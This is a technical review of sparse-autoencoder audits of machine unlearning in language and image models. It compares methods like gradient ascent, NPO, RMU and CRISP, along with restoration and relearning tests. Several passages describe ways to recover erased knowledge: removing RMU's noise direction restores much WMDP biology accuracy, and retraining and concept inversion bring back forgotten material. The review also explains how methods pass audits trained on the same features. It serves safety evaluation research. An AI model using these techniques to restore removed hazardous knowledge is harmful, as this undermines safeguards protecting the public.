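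Seo and Kim applied gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and a method designed for diffusion language models to LLaDA-8B. The cybersecurity score was 43.0% before unlearning and between 42.6% and 43.1% afterward. The models had unlearned almost nothing, so their feature readings would have been useless for comparing the methods.

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an unusual system that leaves the model's weights alone and uses SAE features as a detector. When the features indicate that a response concerns the forgotten material, the system replaces the response with "I don't know." The system suppresses the knowledge by design, so an audit of the underlying model would find every feature exactly as active as before, even though the system does very well on output tests.

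### Why a method can pass its own audit

Low readings are weak evidence of removal when the training aimed at the same features, and the loss that Yamashita and colleagues use makes this easy to see. Let $u_j$ be the encoder's value for feature $j$ before it sets low values to zero. At each layer, training on the person's name minimizes

$$\sum_{j\ \text{known}} \max(u_j + 1,\ 0) + \sum_{j\ \text{unknown}} \max(1 - u_j,\ 0).$$

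The loss reaches zero when every known-name feature is at −1 or below and every unknown-name feature is at 1 or above. That silences every known-name feature and makes every unknown-name feature fire, which is the audit's criterion for success. The audit also uses the same dictionaries and takes its features from the top and bottom of the same ranking. CRISP's loss likewise includes the average strength of its selected features on forget-set text.

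The knowledge can remain because each feature measures the activation along only one direction. In an invented example, activations have two entries and the original activation is (3, 4). The feature used in training depends only on the first entry, and the smallest change that sets it to zero gives (0, 4).

| What reads the activation | Direction | Before | After | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
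| Feature used in training | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Feature from another dictionary | (0.8, 0.6) | 4.8 | 2.4 | 50% |
| Later layers of the model | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 3.2 | 64% |

An auditor who used only the first feature would report complete removal, while the later layers still received most of the signal.

Seo and Kim got a similar result in one run, where they trained LLaDA-8B to shrink the part of its activations along the directions of 64 selected features at one layer. The squared size of that part fell by 86% on held-out forget-set texts, but the cybersecurity score fell only from 43.0% to 38.2%, with chance at 25%. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an attack restored 90 of 91 biology answers that clamping SAE features had suppressed, with no measured change in the clamped features.

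The problem also biases comparisons between methods. Gradient ascent never used the SAE, so Yamashita and colleagues' readings for it are a real test. The readings for their own method partly reflect its training loss, so the case for that method depends more on the attribute rate.

An independent check can use a layer where the unlearning method did not suppress features. On Gemma 2 2B, the best CRISP settings suppressed features at the even-numbered layers from 4 to 14, so an auditor could read layer 20. Layer 13 would be a poor choice because each layer adds to the activation it receives, so neighboring layers have similar activations. On Llama, the best biology settings suppressed features at the even-numbered layers from 4 to 28 out of 32, which leaves few layers for an independent check.

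Another dictionary for the same layer can also be used, but it is only partly independent if its features point in similar directions. It also needs features specific to the target, which are hard to get when the target is a single person. Zehavi and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and picked the five most selective features for each invented author. On average, these features responded only 1.9 times as strongly to that author as to other text. When they trained an SAE to distinguish each author from background text, the ratio rose to 24.5.

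They suggest that ordinary SAE training is partly to blame. It rewards the dictionary for reconstructing whatever is large in the activations, and facts about one author are a small part of them. To estimate how small, they found the three directions that accounted for most of the background activations and removed them from the forget-set activations. The three largest remaining directions had about 1/329 of the background directions' energy (their total squared size). An auditor checking one person's data may therefore need a dictionary built for that purpose.

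The most independent check uses a different kind of measurement, such as the attribute rate or an attempt to retrain the knowledge back into the model.

### Measurements without an SAE

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, studied individual neurons. By a neuron they mean one entry of the vectors inside the model's attention and feed-forward components. For a question $x$ and its correct answer $y$, they define the influence of neuron $i$ at a given token as

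$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's value and $P(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives the answer. A positive result means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one that it works against it.

Unlearning that removes knowledge should reduce the influence supporting an answer, while unlearning that only suppresses it could leave that support in place and increase the opposition. For example, if support totals 10 and opposition totals 2 before unlearning, totals of 1 and 2 afterward would suggest removal, and totals of 9 and 12 would suggest suppression.

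Yang and colleagues measured both changes in Llama 3.2 3B after unlearning with gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU and DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. They used questions about celebrities and added up the changes in the most affected neurons. With most methods, opposition grew substantially more than support fell. They call the neurons behind this new opposition "spurious unlearning neurons". In the gradient-difference model, these were mainly in the attention components that determine which other tokens each token draws information from.

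This related measurement doesn't show how SAE features would have behaved, but it suggests that an auditor who tracks only the original forget-associated features could miss the mechanism of suppression, because the new opposing influences may appear only as features that have become stronger. The influence measure can also mislead, because when an answer becomes very improbable, its derivative tends to shrink, so the measured support can fall even if the model has lost nothing. This error would make suppression look like removal, so it can't easily explain the result.

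Yang and colleagues also retrained each model on a tenth of the forgotten questions and tested it on the rest. They left out questions that the unlearned model had still answered correctly, so accuracy before retraining was zero for every method.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B after retraining | Qwen 2.5 3B after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 53% |
| RMU | 53% | 42% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 28% |
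| DPO | 32% | 48% |
| NPO | 18% | 23% |

The questions have three options, so a model that went back to guessing would score about 33%. Gradient ascent and RMU score above this on both models. NPO scores below it on both, so its scores are no evidence that the knowledge came back. But when Yang and colleagues retrained on 30% of the questions, NPO reached 48% on Qwen while staying at 19% on Llama. These percentages are rough because the forget set has only about 33 questions.

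The ranking also depends on the material being unlearned. On TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten questions brought the RMU model's overlap with the correct answers back to 88%, close to the original 90%. The model unlearned with gradient ascent recovered only to 49%.

Yang and colleagues propose SSIUU, a method that penalizes growth in the opposing influence. Its low opposing influence after training is therefore another case of a method passing a test on the quantity it was trained on. SSIUU also does well on retraining, a more independent test, with 15% on Llama and 5% on Qwen after retraining on a tenth of the questions.

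In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) take many questions that name a subject and pair each with a paraphrase that omits the name. For each pair, they subtract the model's activation on one version from its activation on the other. These differences tend to point the same way if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. Across ten language models, this separated Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors.

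They then applied gradient ascent, DPO, two versions of NPO, and RMU to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The measure distinguished RMU from gradient ascent and DPO even when their output scores were about the same. Putting examples in the prompt was also less successful at recovering the knowledge when there was more scatter, with a rank correlation of −0.51. The direction of this relationship could differ for other attacks, so scatter is not a general measure of removal. It is especially hard to interpret for RMU, which disturbs activations during training.

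*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much information about the forgotten data remains in the model's representations. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, attacks were more successful when more of this information remained.

### How far the results agree

A single comparison of SAE features is not enough to rank the methods. The evidence is most consistent for gradient ascent, where the attribute rate, the neuron measurements and the retraining tests all point to suppression. Yamashita and colleagues' conclusion and the neuron measurements also point to suppression for NPO, but retraining on a tenth of the questions did not restore the knowledge. The evidence is least clear for RMU. Yang and colleagues found it easy to reverse, Peleg and colleagues found that it changes activations differently from gradient ascent, and Yamashita and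 colleagues draw no conclusion about its features. There are no feature readings to compare for CRISP and ELM.

| Method | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Llama 3.1 8B | SAE features for known and unknown names (Yamashita and colleagues) | Known-name features partly weakened, unknown-name features not strengthened |
| Gradient ascent | Llama 3.1 8B | Attribute rate, no SAE (Yamashita and colleagues) | Virtually unchanged |
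| NPO | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | SAE features and attribute rate (Yamashita and colleagues) | Charts only; general conclusion that representations stay largely intact |
| RMU | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | SAE features and attribute rate (Yamashita and colleagues) | Charts only; no stated conclusion |
| Yamashita and colleagues' method | Llama 3.1 8B | SAE features also used in training (Yamashita and colleagues) | Both groups moved as intended |
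| Yamashita and colleagues' method | Llama 3.1 8B | Attribute rate, no SAE (Yamashita and colleagues) | Substantially lower |
| CRISP, RMU, ELM | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B | WMDP accuracy (Ashuach and colleagues) | Large drops in biology, smaller ones in cybersecurity; no feature readings after unlearning |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, DPO, NPO, RMU | Llama 3.2 3B | Influence of neurons, no SAE (Yang and colleagues) | Opposition mostly grew more than support fell |
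| Gradient ascent, DPO, NPO, RMU | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Scatter of activation differences, no SAE (Peleg and colleagues) | RMU differs from gradient ascent and DPO |

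## Can an unlearned model be made to use the original features again?

Unlearned image models can often be made to use the original features again. After researchers copied feature values from the original models into the unlearned ones, a classifier recognized birds again and an image generator drew cats again. It is harder to tell how much knowledge the unlearned models still held, because the copied values themselves carry information about birds and cats.

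A restoration test checks whether an unlearned model can use the original features again. Low persistence shows that a feature has weakened, but the later layers may still be able to use it if it is restored. The auditor runs the unlearned model up to a chosen layer, changes the selected features there, and then runs the remaining layers with their unlearned weights. If the forgotten behavior returns, those layers can still use the features to produce it.

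### The restoration formula

Jang and colleagues run the original and the unlearned model on the same picture and encode both activations with the SAE. For each selected feature $j$, they replace the unlearned model's value with

$$z_j^{\text{new}} = z_j^{\text{unl}} + \alpha\left(z_j^{\text{orig}} - z_j^{\text{unl}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a multiplier. They then decode the result and pass it to the next layer of the unlearned model.

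At $\alpha = 1$ the new value equals the original, but Jang and colleagues use $\alpha = 10$. If a bird feature has strength 4 in the original model and 1 in the unlearned model, the new value is 1 + 10 × 3 = 31, nearly eight times the original. They say the features match the original model after this step, which is true only at $\alpha = 1$.

The formula can fail to detect the simplest kind of suppression. If a feature has strength 4 in both models, the difference is zero and the value stays at 4 whatever the multiplier. The formula therefore changes nothing in a model that computes everything as before and scrambles only its last layer. The model's accuracy stays at zero, and an auditor who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the knowledge had been removed. The auditor could avoid this mistake by checking the persistence readings, which would show every feature still at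 full strength.

### Twelve methods on an image classifier

Jang and colleagues used ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts a picture into patches and processes them as tokens through 12 layers. It had already been trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million photos in some 21,000 categories. They trained one copy further on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and another on ImageNette, which has ten classes from ImageNet. They then used 12 methods to make the first model unlearn birds and the second unlearn gas pumps.

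They restored 20 bird features or 40 gas-pump features in one layer at a time. The table gives the model's accuracy on pictures of the forgotten class for nine of the methods.

| Method | Birds, before | Birds, restored at layer 8 / 9 / 10 | Gas pumps, before | Gas pumps, restored at layer 8 / 9 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the retain set | 0% | 95.7 / 99.6 / 99.4% | 0% | 43.4 / 84.8 / 99.0% |
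| RandomLabel (trains on the forget set with random labels) | 0% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 0% | 4.3 / 82.8 / 99.8% |
| AdvNegGrad (gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set) | 0% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 0% | 1.0 / 21.1 / 82.0% |
| SCRUB (trains away from the original model's answers on the forget set) | 6.0% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 0% | 0.3 / 0.5 / 95.9% |
| SalUn (changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set) | 0% | 63.3 / 72.8 / 96.3% | 0% | 33.2 / 97.1 / 100% |
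| L1-Sparse (trains on the retain set while pushing weights towards zero) | 0% | 97.6 / 99.1 / 99.4% | 0% | 84.7 / 91.2 / 96.9% |
| Bad-T (imitates an untrained model on the forget set) | 9.5% | 0.5 / 0.6 / 0% | 0.2% | 2.9 / 7.4 / 1.2% |
| CF-K (trains the last $k$ layers further on the retain set) | 12.2% | 0.1 / 0.9 / 27.2% | 0.7% | 0 / 0 / 0.2% |
| EU-K (resets and retrains the last $k$ layers on the retain set) | 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% |

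On both datasets, eight of the 12 methods went above 80% for at least one layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class, and that methods like EU-K, which change the layers themselves, come closer to deleting it.

The gas-pump results depend heavily on the layer. After SCRUB, restoring the features at layer 9 recovered almost no accuracy, while restoring them at layer 10 brought accuracy to 95.9%. Jang and colleagues think that information about a class is concentrated in certain layers, which lie deeper when the pictures are more complex. A simpler explanation is that the original model has nearly finished classifying the picture by layer 10, so the unlearned model has little left to compute once those features are restored.

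### Retraining fails the test too

Retraining on the retain set is the usual definition of successful unlearning, yet the retrained bird model went from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%. This is probably because the model started from pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which includes many pictures of birds, and training on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes did not remove what it had learned from them. Jang and colleagues give this explanation and treat the result as a failure of retraining.

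Whether recovering the original features counts as a failure depends on what the model was supposed to forget. If a developer wants a model with no concept of a bird, the test correctly reports a failure. But if a photographer has asked for her bird pictures to be removed from the CIFAR-10 training data, the retrained model fully meets her request, and the test wrongly reports a failure. The test responds to general visual features in the same way, whatever data they came from.

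Other kinds of recovery have the same problem. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applied relearning attacks to retrained image classifiers that scored 0% on the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, one attack raised that score to between 19.6% and 89.4%, and another raised it to between 1% and 39.8%. Since even retrained models recover, the useful measure is how much more an unlearned model recovers than a retrained one.

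By that measure, the bird results give little evidence against any of the methods, since none of them beat the retrained model by more than 4.3 percentage points at any layer. The gas pump results distinguish the methods better. At layer 8, L1-Sparse reached 84.7% and the retrained model 43.4%, which suggests that L1-Sparse left more knowledge of the class in the model than retraining did. RandomLabel and AdvNegGrad recovered far less than the retrained model at that layer.

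It is less clear why a model retrained on nine classes would answer "bird", since retraining included no examples of birds. Jang and colleagues do not say how they initialized the weights for the "bird" output. If those weights started out random, retraining could only have pushed the output down for images of the other nine classes. When the multiplier moves an activation far from those classes, the model might then answer "bird" by elimination.

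### What the original model supplied

The original values come from running the original model on the same picture that the unlearned model is classifying. Jang and colleagues chose features that detect the class well, so when the picture shows a bird, those values already identify it as one. Copying them into the unlearned model gives it that answer, and its remaining layers only have to connect the answer to the right label.

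That connection still matters, and a control could show how specific it is. The auditor would copy the original values of 20 random features with the same multiplier. If accuracy on birds also rose, the choice of features would not matter. Jang and colleagues report no such control for restoration, though they did switch the selected features off in the original model, which shows that the original model relies on them. They also don't report how the restored models classify pictures of other classes, which would show whether the intervention makes the model answer "bird" too readily.

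Which model supplies the features also matters. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) took them from retrained image classifiers instead of the original one. They found the features without an SAE, by statistically analyzing activations across several training runs. Adding features that only the retrained models had, and removing features that only the unlearned models had, generally brought the unlearned models closer to the retrained ones.

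Passing activations through an SAE can also change a model's output even when no feature is edited. Jang and colleagues describe feeding the decoded activation into the next layer and do not mention adding back the reconstruction residual. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of passing activations through an SAE in an image generator that had been edited to erase cats. Without any change to the features, cats reappeared in 16% to 34% of the test images, depending on how long the SAE had been trained. The SAE was trained only on the original model's activations, so it may make the edited model's activations resemble them. A restoration test that drops the residual therefore needs a control run that passes activations through the SAE without restoring any features.

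### Why EU-K scores zero

Jang and colleagues present EU-K as their clearest case of deletion. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) introduced the method, which freezes the earlier layers and retrains the last $k$ from scratch on the retain set. The frozen layers and any bird features they compute stay the same as in the original model.

The meaning of the 0% depends on $k$, which Jang and colleagues do not report.

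- Suppose the reset starts after layer 10. Both models then have identical activations at layers 8, 9 and 10, and the restoration formula changes nothing. The score would be 0% even though every bird feature was still at full strength.
- Suppose the reset starts before layer 8. The new layers have learned their own directions for the nine remaining classes, and nothing in their training gave them a use for the direction that used to stand for birds. The 0% could then mean that they cannot read the restored features, while the frozen layers below still tell birds from other animals.

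Jang and colleagues classify EU-K among the methods that alter intermediate layers, which suggests the second case. But they define deletion as the class being gone from every layer, and a score of 0% at three layers doesn't establish that. Knowing the value of $k$ and measuring persistence at each layer would largely settle the question.

The low scores for CF-K raise the same doubt, because CF-K also freezes the earlier layers. One of these scores is also odd because accuracy fell from 12.2% to 0.1% when Jang and colleagues restored the bird features at layer 8. If layer 8 was frozen, the formula cannot have caused that drop, and the most likely cause is information lost in the SAE.

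### A fixed direction in an image generator

Shi and colleagues' SAE-Audit procedure avoids several of these problems. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates images from text prompts, with six erasure methods and 13 concepts: four kinds of object, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity.

They take the ten features at each of three blocks that were most specific to the concept and lost most of their response in the edited model. The value they supply for feature $j$ is $\mu_{N,j}$, its mean contrast between the paired prompts in the original model. All other features get zero. If $\pi$ is the list of these values, the intervention changes each activation $h$ to

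$$h' = h + \alpha\, s \odot (W_{\text{dec}}\,\pi),$$

where $s$ converts each entry from the SAE's scale back to the model's and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The residual stays in place because the formula only adds to the activation.

For example, suppose two selected features have contrasts of 4 and 2 and directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and $s$ is 1 throughout. At $\alpha = 8$, the intervention adds (32, 16, 0).

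Shi and colleagues insert the same vector at every position in the picture and at each of the 50 drawing steps, whatever the prompt. Unlike the values that Jang and colleagues copy, this vector contains no information about the picture being tested. Shi and colleagues choose its strength, $\alpha$, from seven values between 0.5 and 32, and use the same strength for the control with random features.

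The strengths are often high. In an earlier set of 72 audits, the chosen $\alpha$ was 16 or 32 in 51 cases. To check whether this made the activations abnormal, Shi and colleagues counted how many entries fell outside the range that the edited model normally produces. On average, 0.42% of entries did, compared with 0.22% without any intervention and 0.32% when the original model drew the target. They point out that the combination of entries can be abnormal even when each entry looks normal, but the intervention at least does not work by filling the model with very large values.

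### Which concepts came back

Of the 78 concept-method pairings, 67 were suitable for testing. Seven of the other 11 involved SPEED, which often failed to erase the concept in the first place, so a low number of recoveries for SPEED is not evidence that it erases concepts well.

A detector scores each picture for the target. Shi and colleagues count a pair as recovered if the intervention raises the scores significantly more than the random control does, and if the share of pictures scoring above a strict cutoff is also at least 20 percentage points higher. The table has one column for blocks chosen by the most consistent response to the concept and one for blocks chosen by the largest response.

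| Concepts | Pairs tested | Recovered, most consistent response | Recovered, largest response | Recovered under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| Nudity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Painters' styles | 19 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 67 | 22 | 37 | 40 |

Objects and nudity were recovered in 26 of 28 pairs, and styles and copyrighted material in 14 of 39. All five style recoveries were of Seurat's style, one for each method tested on it. The total of 40 is somewhat inflated because each pair had two chances on the same test scenes.

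On average, restoring the features that the edit had weakened brought the target back in 22% of test pictures at the first set of blocks and 40% at the second, compared with 2% for the random features. Restoring features that had kept their response after the edit brought it back in only 4% of pictures at the first set of blocks, so the weakened features do seem to be the ones that matter for producing the target.

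Five of the erasure methods change only the cross-attention weights, through which the text prompt influences the picture. ESD-u instead changes other parts of the image network and leaves cross-attention alone. The five cross-attention methods had 35 recoveries in 54 pairs, while ESD-u had 5 in 13, with none at the first set of blocks. This makes sense if cross-attention edits mostly stop the word "cat" from reaching layers that could still draw a cat, though the methods differ in other respects too.

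### What the detector counted as a recovery

Some of the recovered pictures are poor. With the intervention at the second set of blocks, the detector found bicycles in every test picture for all five methods. The prompts also asked for a person with the bicycle. People were visible in almost all the pictures before the intervention but in only 1% afterward, because repeated bicycle frames filled the image.

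The Seurat results are also weaker than they look, because the style that came back was mostly a surface of colored dots. The detector chose among 40 painters and five general labels, and for one method it labeled 94% of the test pictures as Seurat. When Shi and colleagues added "a pointillist painting" to the choices, that rate fell to 19%, while the rate for the original model's Seurat pictures fell only from 88% to 75%.

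When an intervention falls short of the cutoff, the pictures often contain pieces of the target. Shi and colleagues show cat fur filling the frame without a cat, a grey suit with a gloved hand in Spider-Man's web-shooting pose, and a white animal with Pikachu's ears and eyes. This is perhaps to be expected, because a single direction applied everywhere doesn't specify where things should go.

Human ratings give more detail on one case, cats erased with UCE, one of the cross-attention methods. Three raters looked at 20 pictures from each condition and judged whether the cat was recognizable, whether the rest of the prompt was there, and whether the scene was arranged as described. By majority vote, 10 of the 20 pictures with the intervention met all three criteria, compared with 1 of 20 with the random control and 16 of 20 from the original model.

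### Tests fixed in advance

Shi and colleagues call their main results exploratory. They decided how to average the contrasts after seeing some test results, and the second set of blocks reused scenes they had already inspected. They therefore ran two more tests, fixing the procedure before generating any test pictures.

| Condition | Cats erased with UCE, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | English springers erased, FLUX.1-schnell |
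|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Edited model | 0 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Edited model, random control | 0 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Edited model, intervention | 7 of 48 | 11 of 48 |

The intervention still brought back cats, but less often than in the main study, where it worked on 76% of pictures for this pair. The main study used only cases where the original model drew a clear cat. The new test kept every case, and even the original model's pictures passed the detector's cutoff in only 21. Measured against those 21, the intervention recovered a third. The gain of 15 percentage points is also below the 20 that Shi and colleagues required for a recovery.

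In the test on FLUX.1-schnell, a different image generator, with the English springer, a breed of dog, the intervention beat the random control by three pictures. The detector's average score was also 0.03 higher with the intervention than with the random control, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. But the random control raised the average too, so part of the intervention's effect is not specific to springers. Results from one breed and one erasure method are weak evidence that the approach carries over to other generators.

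### What a success shows

A successful restoration shows that the unlearned model's later layers produce the target when the auditor supplies the direction. It doesn't measure how much knowledge the model would have had without help, because the auditor put in part of what the test recovers.

Shi and colleagues demonstrated this by applying an early version of their direction for cats to 40 prompts that asked for a dog. They used a model from which ESD-x, another cross-attention method, had erased cats. The detector found a cat in 29 of the pictures, compared with 2 without the intervention and 3 with the random control. Half of the pictures no longer contained a recognizable dog. On 40 prompts for trucks, the direction added cats to 5 pictures. In effect, applying the direction is like adding the word "cat" to the prompt.

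In a further check on cats erased with UCE, Shi and colleagues set the edited model's own values on the selected features to zero and supplied nothing from the original model. No cats appeared, so the effect came from the original model's values.

Three explanations remain possible. The edit may have weakened a signal that the later layers can still use, so strengthening it is enough. It may have cut one route from the prompt to those layers, which the intervention bypasses. Or the direction may carry enough information about cats for a model with general drawing skills to construct one. The first two would be suppression. In the third, the model may have lost something specific about cats that the auditor's intervention then supplied.

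The third explanation can't fully account for the results. One vector repeated across the image does not specify whiskers or the angle of an ear, and the raters saw recognizable cats, so the edited model must have contributed a good deal. Directions that Shi and colleagues built for other concepts brought the target back in only 4% of pictures, so the response is fairly specific. But a model that can draw dogs and lions has most of what it needs to draw a cat, so we can't tell from these results how much of the contribution was knowledge of cats in particular.

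Neither study includes a model trained from random weights without the forgotten class. Applying the same direction to such a model might be inconclusive anyway, because the original model's direction for cats would probably have no meaning in that model.

Both restoration tests require the original model. An attacker who has that model can already use it to recognize birds or draw cats, so the intervention gives them no new ability. For a privacy or safety decision, the tests are useful as evidence that the unlearned model may be open to attacks that don't require the original.

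### What a failure covers

If restoration fails, the auditor knows only that the features, layers and strengths they tried did not bring the behavior back, and other choices may succeed. Nudity erased with ESD-u came back in 8% of pictures when restoration was applied at one set of blocks and in 48% when it was applied at the other.

The choice of features matters as much as the choice of layer. On the 48 new cat scenes, Shi and colleagues compared several rules for selecting ten features per block, keeping the dictionaries, strength and size of push the same. The edited model drew 8 cats with their own rule and 21, as many as the original model, with a rule from SAeUron, an erasure method that also uses SAE features. An auditor who used only Shi and colleagues' rule would have underestimated what the edited model could still do.

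Attacks with more freedom also recover more. Concept Inversion trains a new input token on 25 reference pictures of the target until the edited model generates it. At the first set of blocks, SAE-Audit recovered 22 of the 67 pairs, while Concept Inversion recovered 56. After ESD-x erased Van Gogh's style, SAE-Audit found nothing at those blocks, but Concept Inversion succeeded on every test picture. The reference pictures also supply information about the target, so these successes may not come from knowledge left in the model. But they show that SAE-Audit's failure doesn't prove the knowledge was removed.

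Shi and colleagues tested whether their choice of features had caused the failure by replacing all of the edited model's activations at the same blocks with the original model's, at every drawing step. This also failed for Van Gogh under ESD-x and for nudity under ESD-u, although an attack that edits the weights recovered both. So in these cases, probably no selection of features at those blocks would have worked. They conclude that a failed restoration never proves that the concept is gone.

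Monet's style is the best example of why. Neither version of SAE-Audit brought it back for any unlearning method, and neither did the attacks that had reference pictures or could edit the weights. But Shi and colleagues also computed a direction without an SAE, from the average difference between activations with and without the style. For ESD-u, this direction brought back Monet's brushwork in 88% of the test pictures.

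## Is a dictionary still valid once unlearning has changed the weights?

Most feature audits apply an SAE trained on the original model to the unlearned one. A feature can therefore stop activating just because its signal has moved elsewhere in activation space, or become active by coincidence, so the auditor should check how well the dictionary fits the new model before relying on persistence scores.

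Even ordinary fine-tuning changes SAE codes a great deal. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained four copies of Google's small open model Gemma 3 1B on four different tasks and compared each copy with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The activations' similarity was at least 0.96 at every layer tested. But after training on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity of the SAE codes was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22.

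These figures are compatible. At a similarity of 0.96, the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is 28% as long as the whole new activation. A shift that large can push many of the dictionary's 262,144 features across their thresholds. Chopra takes the drop as a sign that training really changed the model's representations. That may be right, but nobody had trained these models to forget anything, so a similar drop after unlearning would be weak evidence of forgetting.

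Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give a formula for the cost of an outdated dictionary. It applies to a simplified autoencoder that has no thresholds and keeps only $k$ directions. The best choice is the $k$ directions along which the activations vary most. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the new activations, $P_0$ the projection onto the old directions and $P$ the projection onto the best new ones. The extra reconstruction error from keeping the old dictionary is

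$$S = \text{tr}\left[(P - P_0)\,\Sigma\right] \ge 0.$$

For example, suppose the activations vary along three directions with variances of 9, 4 and 1, and the dictionary keeps the first two, so it misses a variance of 1. If further training changes the variances to 9, 1 and 4, the old dictionary misses 4 where a new one would miss 1, so the extra error is 3. If training only weakens the middle direction from 4 to 2, the old dictionary is still the best one and the extra error is zero. In this simple model, the dictionary fits worse when a signal moves to another direction, but not when it only weakens. A rise in reconstruction error is therefore a warning that a signal may still be present even if its feature is barely active.

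### What RMU does to the readings

RMU is a hard case for any dictionary because it trains the model to produce a random vector on hazardous text. A 2024 analysis compared the original Zephyr-7B with the version Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations began to differ sharply at layer 8, where the RMU model's activations also had a much larger norm. The RMU model seems to add a large, nearly constant vector there, which acts as noise for all later layers.

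The researchers estimated the direction of this noise by subtracting the original model's average activation from the RMU model's, then removed that direction from the RMU model's activations at every layer. The model wrote coherent text again and regained about 71% of its lost accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and 45% on the cybersecurity questions. This suggests that the noise had hidden much of the knowledge and that some other change caused the rest of the loss. The analysis covers one model, and the noise estimate comes from a small set of prompts.

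Nobody seems to have published SAE readings of this model, but the effect on them is easy to derive. Let the noise have length $n$ and direction $r$, so that an activation $x$ becomes $x + nr$. If $w_j$ is the encoder's direction for feature $j$, the encoder's value before any threshold changes from $u_j$ to

$$u_j' = u_j + n\,(w_j \cdot r).$$

If $w_j$ and $r$ are unrelated unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, their dot product $w_j \cdot r$ averages zero and has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 1/64, so noise of length 256 typically shifts a feature up or down by about 4.

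In this invented example, a dictionary has 16,384 features. On a text about viruses, 50 are active at strength 4, and the rest are 3 units below their thresholds. One type of SAE activates every feature above its threshold, while a TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest.

| | No noise | Noise, SAE with thresholds | Noise, TopK SAE that keeps 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features still active | 50 | about 42 | about 7 |
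| Unrelated features active | 0 | about 3,700 | about 43 |

The original signal $x$ is fully intact, yet the TopK dictionary loses 43 of the 50 features because the noise gives other features higher values. An auditor could easily mistake this loss for removal of the knowledge. Testing on more text wouldn't help, because the noise shifts each feature by nearly the same amount on every hazardous prompt. Comparing matched prompts doesn't cancel the shift either if only one prompt in each pair triggers the noise.

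The noise can also make a model appear to still hold the knowledge. RMU's training target is the random vector alone, without $x$. If training reached that target, the readings would reflect only the noise, and any forget-associated feature that happened to point in the same direction as the random vector would fire strongly on hazardous text.

The result also depends on the SAE's layer. Before layer 8, the original and unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B have similar activations on hazardous prompts, so an SAE there would probably show high persistence. An SAE a few layers later would receive mostly noise.

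### Checking the fit

The most direct check is to measure the dictionary's reconstruction error, usually as the fraction of variance unexplained. This is the average squared length of the residual divided by the variance of the activations. The auditor computes it for the original and unlearned models on the forget and retain sets. RMU's noise should raise the unlearned model's error only on the forget set, since few features point along a random direction. A rise on both sets would mean that the dictionary fits the unlearned model's activations less well in general.

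There is no universal cutoff for a good fit. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's public SAEs to pruned models. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda selects weights using both their size and the size of the activations.

| Model | Pruning | Variance unexplained | Active features per token |
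|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| | Magnitude, 50% of weights | 0.077 | 4.5 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 |
| | Magnitude, 30% | 0.369 | 52.9 |
| | Wanda, 30% | 0.283 | 93.1 |

The dictionary for the intact Gemma 2 2B has a larger reconstruction error than the one for the heavily pruned Gemma 3 1B, so a dictionary's error on a changed model can be fairly compared only with its own error on the original model. The table also shows that inactive features can wrongly suggest that a model has unlearned a topic. Magnitude pruning silenced more than half of the features normally active in Gemma 3 1B, although it didn't target any topic.

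An SAE can have a low total error and still rebuild some activations badly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a vision model in which the longest activation was 57 times as long as the median. The SAE left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, because it rebuilt the few huge activations that made up most of the variance, but it left 34% unexplained on the patches that carry the picture's content. RMU's noise could have the same effect on any SAE trained on the unlearned model, because the SAE would learn to rebuild the noise and its total error would be low. The auditor should therefore also compute the error after removing the noise direction.

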